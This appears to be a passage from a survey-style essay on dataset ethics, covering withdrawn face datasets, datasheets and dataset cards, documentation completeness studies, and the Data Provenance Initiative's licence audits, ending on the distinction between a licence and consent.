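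The paper's plan for sharing its test set shows that a withdrawal can confuse even careful researchers. To avoid spreading the pictures, the team releases only lists of identity keys and filenames, and tells users to get the images from the original providers under the original licences. But Microsoft no longer provides MS-Celeb-1M, and the makers of MegaFace, another of the paper's sources, have stopped distributing it. The paper also says that none of the licences forbids sharing such lists, which may be correct, because a list of filenames is arguably not a derivative. But MS1MV2 is clearly a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, and Microsoft's licence didn't allow anyone to distribute it.

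Both papers are about protecting privacy, and their authors could argue that a method for hiding or forgetting faces has to be tested on real faces. The papers show that the data was still available six or seven years after its withdrawal and that these authors saw no reason to avoid it, but two papers can't show how common such use is now.

### Why people in the pictures can rarely object

To object, a person has to learn that the dataset exists, find out that she is in it, and reach someone who can remove her. Each step is hard. The annotations in DukeMTMC distinguish 2,834 people without naming them, so a former student would have to search for herself in hours of video that Duke no longer offers. MS-Celeb-1M has keys that correspond to names, but most people on the list had no reason to think that Microsoft considered them celebrities. If the images were used to train a model, like NudeNet's,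 the model contains no pictures for her to search.

Withdrawal makes some of this harder because it removes the page where a person could have read about the dataset and found an address to write to. Search tools disappear too. Hong and colleagues found that LAION-5B's public search site, which its makers had recommended for finding one's own pictures, is no longer accessible. Someone with the technical skill can still run the code. Commercial face search engines aren't much help, because a removal request to one affects only its own index. Strangers can also use them to identify the people in a dataset.

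Some newer datasets handle objections better because their makers know the participants and have their consent. *HABIT* (2026), a set of recordings for training robots, promises to remove a participant within 14 business days from every copy its makers control. The consent form warns that they can't recall copies others have already downloaded. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos, plans to have downloaded copies of its data corrected too. Its makers will share the data only with verified academic researchers and keep a list of them. If a participant withdraws, the agreement these researchers signed will require them to delete that person's recordings.

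Derived datasets can undo such promises. According to the datasheet for *RLDF* (2026), a dataset of partly faked faces built from an earlier collection, if someone withdraws from that collection, the matching items in RLDF must also be removed. But the datasheet also includes a promise never to delete old versions, so that other researchers can reproduce published results. Someone who withdraws could therefore remain in older versions that are still available on request. Reproducing results is generally a good reason to keep old data, but it shouldn't outweigh a withdrawal of consent. The makers could record what they removed so that later researchers can account for the small difference.

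### Who should look after a released dataset

A dataset's makers can't foresee everything that people will do with it. When LFW came out in 2007, face recognition was too poor for most commercial uses. In 2010 the best program was right 84.5% of the time on LFW's easiest test, and by 2021 the best was right 99.9% of the time. Companies began to advertise their scores. Of the 38 results posted on LFW's website before 2014, 3 were commercial, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. In 2019, LFW's makers added a warning against judging commercial products by their LFW scores.

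Peng and colleagues want several groups to share the work of looking after a dataset, which they call stewardship. Dataset makers would state whether the licence covers trained models, keep the documentation in a permanent repository and watch how people use the data. Conferences would require authors to name and justify each dataset and to check whether its makers have withdrawn it. Users would read the documentation and identify the exact version they used. Luccioni and colleagues also want hosts to provide a central repository that gives each dataset a permanent identifier and keeps a report on why its makers withdrew it. Some hosts already warn users about withdrawn datasets. For example, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows a Papers with Code page for Tiny Images with a warning that nobody should use the dataset.

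All this takes time, and most of the work would fall on dataset makers. Those who spoke to Peng and colleagues said that their work is already undervalued and that a duty of stewardship could discourage them further. An independent organisation could take over the job, but the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* doubts that anyone would fund it properly while academia rewards new results. Some datasets no longer have an active maker. For abandoned benchmarks (datasets used to compare models), *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish their own lists of those to stop using.

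Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for each group to assume that another has done the checking. Duke's ethics board had set sensible terms, but the dataset was public for more than two years before press reports led the board to investigate. Putting more duties in writing would not have helped unless somebody had compared the dataset's website with what the board had approved.

Conferences and journals are probably the best place to start. Duke could do very little about the 72 uses that went through derivatives, whereas reviewers see every paper before publication and can ask about its data with almost no extra work. Compiling the list they would check against is harder, since it has to include derivatives under all their names, and even Peng and colleagues couldn't find them all. A metadata field for parent datasets, which the NeurIPS 2026 rule covers, should make such a list easier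 to maintain.

Publishers have begun to act, with limited effect so far. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer-vision conferences, now caution authors against using withdrawn data, though this is weaker than a ban. Enforcement after publication is slow. Retraction Watch reports that journals have retracted several papers that used problematic Kaggle datasets, including one in Scientific Reports in June 2026, but that other journals have since published more such papers.

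Users have their own reason to check a dataset for problems, because some datasets carry legal risk even for people who don't know about the problems. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* cites the legal trouble Google, Microsoft and Amazon had over a face dataset from IBM. This risk will probably matter more to a company's lawyers than to a doctoral student who needs a standard test quickly.

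There is also a case against withdrawing datasets at all. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which Birhane co-wrote, calls retraction "the path of least resistance" and argues that it stops outsiders from studying a dataset's faults while other people keep using copies. The 2020 audit of Tiny Images recommended removing the offensive categories and, where a category was worth keeping, replacing its pictures with ones that people had agreed to and been paid for. It did not ask MIT to withdraw the dataset. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane writes that the decision to retire it raises questions of its own.

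*Multimodal datasets* favours a stricter licence that limits use outside research. The history of MS-Celeb-1M gives that idea little support, because its licence was already strict and people ignored it. A closed archive for vetted auditors would be more reliable, and new users would have no official place to download the pictures. That kind of access would have been enough for Thiel's audit of LAION-5B. An archive seems a fair compromise for photographs of people walking to class, but it is harder to defend for the voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet, because it would preserve the images that the women in them would most want deleted.

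## Datasheets for Datasets and how authors fill them in

The 2016 paper on DukeMTMC mentions the overcast sky but not whether the students in the video agreed to appear in it. Its authors had no standard list of what to report about a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed one, and many later templates and surveys build on it.

Datasheets for Datasets takes its idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, however simple, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer can look up what a capacitor tolerates before building it into a circuit, where one bad part can affect the whole system. The analogy is weaker for pictures of people, because an engineer can check a capacitor's datasheet by testing the capacitor, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether the person in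 it agreed to its use.

### The seven groups of questions

The questions roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- **Motivation:** why the team made the dataset, who made it and who paid.
- **Composition:** what the items are, how many there are, whether the dataset relies on outside links, and whether it identifies people or includes sensitive or offensive material.
- **Collection process:** how the team got the data, and what the people in it knew.
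- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the team changed, and whether it kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, and what they shouldn't do with it.
- **Distribution:** who can get it, under what licence, and whether third parties have restricted any of the data.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, how to contact them, what happens to old versions, and how long the team may keep data about people.

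The third group matters most for finding abuse. A team has to explain how it acquired the items, with what tools and over what period. It also has to state who did the collecting, what they were paid, and what any ethics board decided. If the dataset relates to people, Gebru and colleagues then ask five more questions:

1. Did the team get the data from the people directly, or from third parties or other sources such as websites?
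2. Did it notify them? If so, the team should show how and reproduce the exact language of the notice.
3. Did they consent to the collection and use of their data? Again, the team should give the exact language they agreed to.
4. If they consented, could they later revoke that consent, either entirely or for certain uses?
5. Has anyone analysed how the dataset and its use might affect them?

The requests for exact language are probably the most useful part. One of the Duke researchers said posters had warned passers-by about the cameras. A reader with the text of those posters could have checked whether they mentioned a public download.

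But a team that decides its dataset doesn't relate to people may skip all five questions, along with those about identifiable people and sensitive data. ImageNet's competition subset consists mostly of pictures of objects and animals, so its makers could have said in good faith that it didn't relate to people, even though it contained the voyeuristic pictures that Prabhu and Birhane found.

Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the list of questions, partly by writing datasheets for two existing datasets and partly by testing it with product teams at two large American technology companies. Product teams tended to skip an early version's separate section on legal and ethical matters, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations with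 questions about relevant facts. This was sensible, since few companies would let an employee answer "no" to a question about compliance, but it leaves readers to make the legal judgement themselves.

"Datasheets for Datasets" also states that a datasheet is not intended to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so a team that releases image files, as NudeNet's developer did, could answer every question without listing any image's web address.

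### Data statements, the Nutrition Label and Data Cards

Other templates handle provenance somewhat differently. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language data, to record details about the people behind it, including the background of those who labelled it. Those details would be useful for nude images too, since Cintaqia and colleagues often couldn't tell who the labellers were. The Dataset Nutrition Label, modelled on the panel on a food packet, is shorter than a datasheet. It has a separate, compact section for the data's origin, but less room for the details of consent.

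*Data Cards* (2022) has the most detailed provenance section of the three. A team filling in a card describes the source for each collection method, the selection criteria, and any data it collected but left out. If the data came from an earlier dataset, the team also explains how the new one fits the purposes of the old one, and its benefits and limitations by comparison. If the makers of MS1MV2, the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, had filled in a card, they would have had to name their source and compare the two purposes.

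### A datasheet for BookCorpus, six years late

In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of e-books that other researchers, from the University of Toronto and MIT, had introduced in about 2015. Google used BookCorpus to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for GPT models.

The original paper described the contents as 11,038 "free books written by yet unpublished authors" from the web. It also stated that each book had more than 20,000 words, named some of the 16 genres, and gave six statistics, such as the number of sentences. This description doesn't identify the website or mention permission.

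By 2021 the official download was no longer available. The project's page directed visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books, so these writers were not strictly unpublished. Bandy and Vincent downloaded the original files from the team's website through a security flaw, which they reported. The word and sentence counts exactly matched those in the paper, so they very likely had the right data.

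They then worked through the questions. To count the books, they looked for repeated file names and used a program to check whether the files were identical. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 files were unique books, so more than a third were repeats. They also found 98 empty files and 655 that fell short of the stated minimum of 20,000 words.

They searched the text of the books for statements about rights. A sentence telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy appeared 788 times, and one forbidding redistribution for commercial or non-commercial purposes appeared 111 times. They also matched 2,680 of the books to Smashwords listings and found that 406 now cost money.

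Their answers to the questions about collection were mostly discouraging:

| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data come from the authors directly? | No, from Smashwords | The project's web page |
| Did anyone notify the authors? | Probably not | A newspaper's interviews with authors |
| Did the authors consent? | No | Copyright notices in the books, and the same interviews |
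| Could they withdraw? | Probably not | Books that now cost money probably stayed in the dataset |
| Did an ethics board review it? | Probably not | The original paper doesn't mention one |
| Who collected it, and when? | Unknown | The original paper doesn't specify |

The answer about ethics review is the weakest, because a team can get approval without reporting it. The copyright notices are much stronger evidence, since anyone with the files can search for them. Bandy and Vincent acknowledge that their analysis is fairly superficial and that they can't be sure other researchers trained models on exactly these files.

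This kind of reconstruction works unusually well for books. A book often includes its author's name and a copyright notice, and sometimes an email address, so the data itself contains some information about its source. A photograph that a script has resized and saved under a number usually has no such information. Someone writing a retrospective datasheet for NudeNet could count the images and describe what they show, but would have to ask the developer about nearly everything else.

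### How people filled in the templates in 2022 and 2023

Hugging Face's template for dataset cards has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. "Source data" is a subheading under creation, and there is no heading for consent.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Just over 58% had a dataset card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything in it. Those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the non-empty cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads.

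The 86.0% figure comes from a program that checked only whether each of the five headings had some text under it, so a card with a paragraph about labelling under "creation" would count as complete even if it omitted the source of the data. In the same 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

The link between good documentation and downloads also has at least two possible explanations. Good documentation may attract users, or people may document a dataset more carefully when they expect it to be popular. Either way, a dataset's popularity may not matter to someone whose picture is in it, since a single download by the wrong person can be enough to harm them.

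For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected dataset cards in July 2022 and had two people read a random sample of 321 non-empty ones. Only 18% documented who produced the source data, 21% who curated the dataset, and 12% who labelled it, while 43% described the tasks it was meant for.

Documentation was no better on other hosts. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 25 popular datasets on each of four sites in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023.

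| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 95% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the team collected the data | 53% |
| When the team collected it | 19% |
| Whether the people in it consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Possible effects on those people | 0% |

The 5% is two datasets. Rondina and colleagues looked only at the download page, so some of the missing details may be in papers. But a person who finds a dataset on Kaggle will often read only that page.

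They also noticed that sites with a built-in field for a piece of information often had it for nearly every dataset, while sites without the field almost never did. All 50 datasets from two of the sites listed licence terms, compared with 12 of the 25 from Hugging Face. A host could probably improve documentation considerably by adding separate fields for source and consent, though people may type anything to get past a required field.

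### Newer counts

These studies describe Hugging Face when it was much smaller. By August 2026, it had more than 900,000 datasets according to *AtlasNLP* (2026), about 37 times as many as Yang and colleagues examined. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) looked at 554,300 datasets and found a hosting region for 99.8% of them, but a task for only 12.9% and a language for only 10.2%. Software can fill in the region, but somebody usually has to enter the task and language.

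The newest large study of cards, *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026), covers 11,682 datasets that have a card and at least 500 downloads, so it leaves out the abandoned uploads that lower the average elsewhere. Even so, very few mention their sources. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) gives Kapitsaki's figure as 3.47%, or about 400 datasets. Oreamuno and colleagues read every card in their sample, while Kapitsaki relied largely on automated analysis, which may miss a source mentioned under an unexpected heading. The drop from 18% to 3% since 2022 therefore does not show that reporting has declined.

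Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026), in *The Operationalization Gap*, applied a stricter test to 29,000 dataset descriptions from Hugging Face and Zenodo, another data repository. They looked for a responsible person or body, a statement of origin, and a way to trace that origin. Individual elements appeared occasionally, but descriptions with all three were "exceptionally rare". Datasets that people had used to train models did somewhat better, though few had all three.

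A good card also helps only if a reader can find the dataset a model was trained on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the metadata. Of the 3,338 datasets the paper could trace through these declarations, 34.7% had no README, the file that contains the card.

Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, studied 6,481 cards for datasets with their own published papers. Even in these cards, the technical fields were the fullest, and those on privacy, law, ethics and limitations were much thinner. Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2023.

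### A low score from the authors of a rival standard

*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four widely used medical imaging datasets against 22 criteria. The average was 29% overall and only 8% for provenance. These scores call for caution because Muthu and Shalen took the criteria from their own new documentation standard, and datasets that predate a standard will naturally do badly on it.

"Provenance" here also covers only labelling. The five criteria are who labelled each scan, their credentials, the tool they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed the work. A dataset could meet all five without recording which hospital the scans came from or whether the patients agreed to their use. The 8% is therefore good evidence that labelling records are sparse, but it doesn't measure consent.

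To demonstrate the standard, Muthu and Shalen converted scans of 100 patients from one of the four datasets. The converted data passes all 21 of their automatic checks, although the radiologists are anonymous and their work is dated only to 2004–2010. Muthu and Shalen count this as a strength, since anyone who opens the file can see how little information it contains. That is fair, but someone who sees only the word "pass" will probably assume that more is known.

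### Nobody checks the answers

Even careful authors make mistakes in datasheets. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 authors wrote the books in BookCorpus, but their calculation transposes two digits, using 7,815 unique books instead of the 7,185 they counted. The correct count gives an estimate of about 3,210. The error is harmless, and readers can correct it only because Bandy and Vincent showed their calculation. A statement such as "all participants consented" usually comes with no supporting detail for readers to check, which is why Gebru and colleagues' request for the exact consent language is valuable.

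LAION-5B's datasheet answers the question about consent, but the answer mainly concerns website owners rather than the people in the pictures. A survey that counts filled fields would still mark the question as answered.

Automatic card writing could make such answers more common. When a dataset's own paper and page lack information, Zhang and colleagues' system fills the gap from the cards of similar datasets. Their example cards mark these passages, which helps, but one dataset's consent procedure is no evidence about another's. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted answering the questions to make a team reconsider its plans.

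### The work earns little credit

A datasheet takes time to write, and an honest one can get its author into trouble. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge both problems, including the legal risk. A team that scraped pictures without permission has little to gain from disclosing it, particularly if describing them as "images from the internet" will get the same paper accepted.

Publishers can influence what authors report to some extent. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track, which encourages authors to use templates such as datasheets, with papers in data journals. Social concerns came up in 58.36% of the NeurIPS papers and 12.35% of the journal papers. Some of that gap must come from subject matter, since journals publish plenty of data that has nothing to do with people, but the gap is large enough that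 encouragement probably accounts for part of it.

Computer vision is the field most concerned with pictures of people, but *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main vision conferences neither required nor actively promoted datasheets at the time. Of the conferences it compared, CVPR had the lowest share of dataset papers reporting guidelines and quality checks.

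Winata and colleagues also found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers described their guidelines at similar rates. They take this to mean that the conference's policy influences even the papers it rejects. It could equally mean that reviewers give documentation little weight when deciding what to accept.

### A complete form can describe unlawful data

If NudeNet's developer had answered every question in a datasheet honestly in 2019, the developer would have named Reddit and the other sites, stated that nobody had notified the people shown or asked for their consent, and mentioned pornography under offensive content. The nearly 680 images that C3P later identified would still have been in the collection, because the developer didn't know about them.

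None of Gebru and colleagues' questions would have prompted a search for those images. For image datasets, it would help to add a question about whether anyone compared the images with lists of known abuse material and, if so, which lists, when, and with what result. Answering "no" takes no extra work, and would warn a university to have the collection checked before its students download it.

Answering a datasheet's questions about consent doesn't obtain that consent. Gebru and colleagues accept that teams often assemble datasets from websites with no way of asking the people in them. Their best reply to this criticism is that teams should read all the questions before collecting anything, when a team that has no consent wording to reproduce can still ask people or choose another source. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a team that decides not to build a dataset leaves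 no datasheet to study.

Most of the cards in these surveys were presumably written after the data was ready, when the only remaining choice was how to describe it. A candid description still has some value for the people in the pictures, because it gives them grounds for a complaint and gives a host a reason to refuse the upload.

### Scoring the documentation instead

Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets fail mainly because nobody can measure them. The answers are free text with no marking scheme, and the checklists that conferences use offer little beyond "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Their alternative, DataRubrics, has ten criteria, including who labelled the data, how the team checked its quality, and whether the code is public. Each criterion has defined categories. A person or language model applying them must give a reason and cite the relevant passage of the paper.

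This would make it harder for authors to get by with vague answers. But none of the ten criteria covers consent, notice or withdrawal, and the "data sources" criterion mainly concerns whether people or a model produced the content, so a dataset of scraped nude images could do very well. *TEDI* (2025), another set of indicators, comes closer to what an auditor of such a dataset needs. Its indicators include whether the documentation mentions a process for removing records, an independent ethics review, an audit, and compliance with the licences of earlier datasets.

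Winata and colleagues tested their criteria on 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS. One expert classified each paper and a second checked the result. The team then rechecked 100 of these classifications with the help of a language model and found that 26% were still wrong, often because the experts had mistaken human annotations for a model's. If two specialists can't reliably tell from a paper whether people or software did the labelling, the paper is probably unclear, and an ordinary reader is unlikely to be able to tell either.

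A better language model would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still depend on what the authors wrote. The instructions for DataRubrics require the model to judge strictly by the paper's content, so an author who invents a consent procedure would pass. These scores can show reviewers which papers omit information, but to catch a false statement, someone has to look at the data or contact the people in it.

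### Whether documentation can replace scrutiny

There is a reasonable case for relying on documentation. A dataset's makers know more about its origins than any outsider will, and a reader can assess their account without opening files that may be illegal to possess. Audits are slow, and few people are qualified to do them. If makers had to give full answers, users could avoid the bad datasets on their own. This would work for many ordinary faults. For example, one line about duplicates would have kept BookCorpus's users from thinking they had 11,038 different books.

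A datasheet works much less well when the makers don't know what their dataset contains. LAION-5B came with a long datasheet and went through ethics review at NeurIPS, but Thiel's team found the links to child sexual abuse material only because it could check the published web addresses. No one could have used the datasheet's answers about notice and consent to work out which of the 5.85 billion entries to check.

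BookCorpus supports the same conclusion. Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates and copyright notices by searching the files, using the template to decide what to look for. An outsider who writes a datasheet is in effect doing a small audit. A datasheet written by the dataset's makers relies mainly on their own account, so it deserves about as much trust as they do.

Datasheets could still help auditors decide where to start. Auditors should give priority to datasets whose makers report that they took data from an anonymous message board, did not get consent and did not check for known abuse images. One site alone hosts more than 900,000 datasets, too many for anyone to read every card, so a program would have to sort them. That is far easier if authors enter their answers in fixed fields, as in Croissant files, than if they write free text.

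## The Data Provenance Initiative's audits of sources and licences

Bandy and Vincent reconstructed the origins of one dataset, BookCorpus, six years after its release. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, has traced the origins of thousands of datasets in less depth. Its members read the documents about each dataset, rather than searching the data for abuse, to find out where the material came from and what its creators allowed others to do with it.

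### What the 2023 audit covered

The first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), traced 44 collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further, typically on instructions paired with good answers. Experts chose the collections because they are widely used. The most popular had more than 10 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, and the largest combined more than 450 datasets.

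The audit recorded three kinds of information:

- **Identifiers:** the dataset's name, its paper, and links to its pages on the main hosting and indexing sites.
- **Characteristics:** languages, tasks, topics, text length, format and date.
- **Provenance:** the licence, the original source of the text, the creators' institutions, whom to credit, and how often people cite or download the dataset.

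Legal experts helped design the procedure that annotators followed for licences. Doctoral students and postdocs read about 500 papers to find the original sources of the text. The team used GPT-4 to pick out passages these readers might have missed and to suggest topics based on 100 examples from each dataset. In 7.0% of the datasets, the team could still identify one source only as "undisclosed web".

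The team published the results in a searchable tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. Users can filter the datasets, for example to show only those that permit commercial use. The tool then produces a Data Provenance Card, which lists the sources, licences and creators of the chosen datasets. Cards are easy to combine, which helps a developer who uses 300 datasets and won't read a datasheet for each. But they have no field for whether the people in the data were told they were included or agreed to it.

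### Tracing one licence in five steps

Alpaca is a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that a Stanford team generated with an OpenAI model. Its licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, requires credit and forbids commercial use. Suppose a programmer converts Alpaca and nine other datasets to a single format and posts the result on GitHub. The programmer adds an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and means it to cover the conversion script. Someone else uploads the merged file to Hugging Face and selects "MIT" as its licence. (Alpaca and its licence are real, but the two repackagings are invented.)

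An annotator who wanted to know the terms for the Alpaca part of that file would go through five steps:

1. Collect every licence that anyone has reported, on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code, in the papers and in the collection itself. This gives MIT twice and CC BY-NC 4.0 once.
2. Keep only licences that the dataset's own authors gave to the data. Both MIT labels drop out, because one covers code and the other comes from an uploader who didn't make Alpaca.
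3. Identify the type of licence, here CC BY-NC 4.0. If the annotator had found nothing, the entry would be "unspecified".
4. Record whether the licence limits the data to non-commercial or academic use, requires credit, or requires derivatives to carry the same terms (a "share-alike" clause). If several licences apply, the strictest counts. Alpaca is non-commercial and requires credit, but has no share-alike clause.
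5. Add facts that a company's lawyers might want. For Alpaca, these include the use of an OpenAI model, since OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models.

Neither person in the example lied, but a company that found the file on Hugging Face would think it could sell a product trained on Alpaca. The restriction disappeared because ten datasets now share one licence label, which the uploader copied from the most convenient place. Mahari and colleagues suspect that this is the usual cause, since contributors often mistake the licence on a repository's code for the licence on its data. If two of the ten datasets had incompatible share-alike clauses, no single licence for the merged file could satisfy both.

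### What the hosting sites got wrong in 2023

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative found that GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the audited datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. By tracing licences, the Initiative reduced the share with no known licence to about 31%. It also reported that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it examined were in a different use category from the licence chosen by the dataset's author, often a more permissive one.

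The detailed counts for Hugging Face give a slightly lower figure, 65%, and show what kind of error it mostly measures.

| What the authors allowed | Datasets | Hugging Face label: commercial use | Hugging Face label: none | Hugging Face label: restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |

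Of the 1,203 datasets in the wrong category, 894 had no licence label on Hugging Face, so the 66% mainly reflects missing information. False labels were less common but more harmful. Authors had restricted 432 of the datasets, and Hugging Face showed 122 of those as free for commercial use. Only 3 of the 856 commercial datasets were shown with a restriction that their authors hadn't imposed. Random carelessness would have produced more errors of this second kind, so the pattern fits the explanation that people copy permissive licences from code.

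These figures depend on two choices by the team. It accepted the licences authors declared without verifying that they had the right to license the material. It also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although someone who never agreed to those terms may not be bound by them. OpenAI's terms made up 12.3% of the licences recorded, so classifying them differently would noticeably shrink the restricted group.

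### Restrictions further up the chain

A dataset's creators can choose a permissive licence even if the website that supplied their data forbids the uses it allows. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, therefore checked the original sources' terms too. They expanded the audit to 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video.

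| Finding | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets whose own licence bars commercial use | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with no licence or statement of intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Data with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The last row measures the amount of data (words or hours), while the other two count datasets, so a few enormous datasets dominate it. One restricted source is also enough to put a dataset in the total. Even so, the gap is very large. Text usually counts as restricted because a commercial model such as OpenAI's wrote some of it. For speech and video, the reason is mostly YouTube, which supplied about 70% of the hours and whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site.

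Longpre and colleagues call the search for licence terms "onerous", because it can mean searching through several code repositories, websites and papers. They left images for future work, so the audit did not cover NudeNet or LAION-5B.

Websites can also change their terms after a crawler has visited. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large training collections: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to retrieve monthly copies of each site's terms of service and robots.txt file from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely shut out at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

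Many site owners failed to express what they wanted. The owners of about 4.5% of the sites had clearly tried to refuse Anthropic's crawler, but they blocked two names that Anthropic said it didn't use and left out the crawler's actual name. Unlike LAION's datasheet, the study doesn't treat a lack of restrictions as agreement to crawling.

Blocking crawlers in 2024 does not remove a site's pages from earlier copies such as C4, which dates from April 2019. The decision to block also belongs to the site's owner. If a forum's owner blocks crawlers to protect advertising revenue, this incidentally protects the people whose pictures are on the forum, but they lose that protection if the owner later sells access to an AI company.

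### The group's proposed standard

The position paper *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argues for a single standard for recording provenance. The standard should work for every kind of data, let others verify the entries, and be structured enough for software to search. It should also allow new fields and keep the credit for each source when someone repackages the data.

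The suggested fields would improve on the 2023 cards by covering private information, sensitive content and links to parent datasets, and by separating consent from copyright and terms of service. But the paper defines the consent field as the uses and audiences that a work's *creators* agree to. The creator of a photograph is normally the photographer, so a team could fill in the field correctly without asking the person in the picture. The suggested fields also don't record whether anyone has compared the files with lists of known abuse images.

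Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies have a reason not to disclose their sources, because doing so makes lawsuits more likely. They suggest that legal authorities consider a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for organisations that give regulators and the public the necessary information. This might lead companies to describe their sources more openly than "images from the internet". The protection would need limits, though. Giving up some copyright claims in return for disclosure may be fair, but a woman whose intimate pictures are in a dataset shouldn't lose her right to sue because its makers disclosed where they got them.

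### Missing records in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use software to cover far more datasets, and they find that licence restrictions still get lost. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project dropped restrictions in the model's licence by adopting a more permissive one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes a similar drift towards permissive licences within families of models.

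*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three declared a licence, a permissive licence on the dataset carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence did so less than 7% of the time. One dataset, wukong100m, consists of images with Chinese captions. Its licence forbids commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept those terms.

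The 95.1% match rate probably overstates how often developers check a dataset's terms, because most of them choose a permissive licence for their software anyway. The low figures for restrictive licences show that someone who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn that the data came with restrictions. They don't prove that thousands of developers broke the law, because it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its data.

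Permissive labels are often poorly supported too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets it checked lacked the licence text, which normally has to accompany any copy.

Records of which models were built from which are no better. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined records of compact and modified language models, such as compressed versions of larger ones. Expert reviewers could identify the general family for 158 of 200 records, but could confirm a single main parent for only 56. The sample was meant to test the method on difficult judgements, so these figures aren't estimates for all models. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a "labor-intensive" search for the origins of datasets used in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The paper reports that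 later datasets had reused material from two of the main sources without explicit credit.

Software can now do much of this searching. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that starts from a dataset's page and finds the papers, code and blog posts connected with it. Other agents pick out the datasets its makers used, ignoring any mentioned only for comparison, and the system then traces each of these datasets in the same way. People review the uncertain cases. Starting from 83 popular text datasets, the system mapped 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

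It found that a dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. The dataset's makers had never added the test, but the problems came in with two earlier datasets. An abuse image can spread through merged datasets in the same way. Once somebody has found it in one, investigators could use a map of this kind to see which others to check and whom to warn.

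### A licence is not consent

The copyright holder grants a licence, while the person shown gives consent. Copyright in a video usually belongs to whoever filmed it, so a man who films a woman with a hidden camera can generally license the recording. An auditor who follows all five steps could record that licence as valid. Conversely, a performer may have signed a consent form for research even though the studio that owns the footage has never licensed it.

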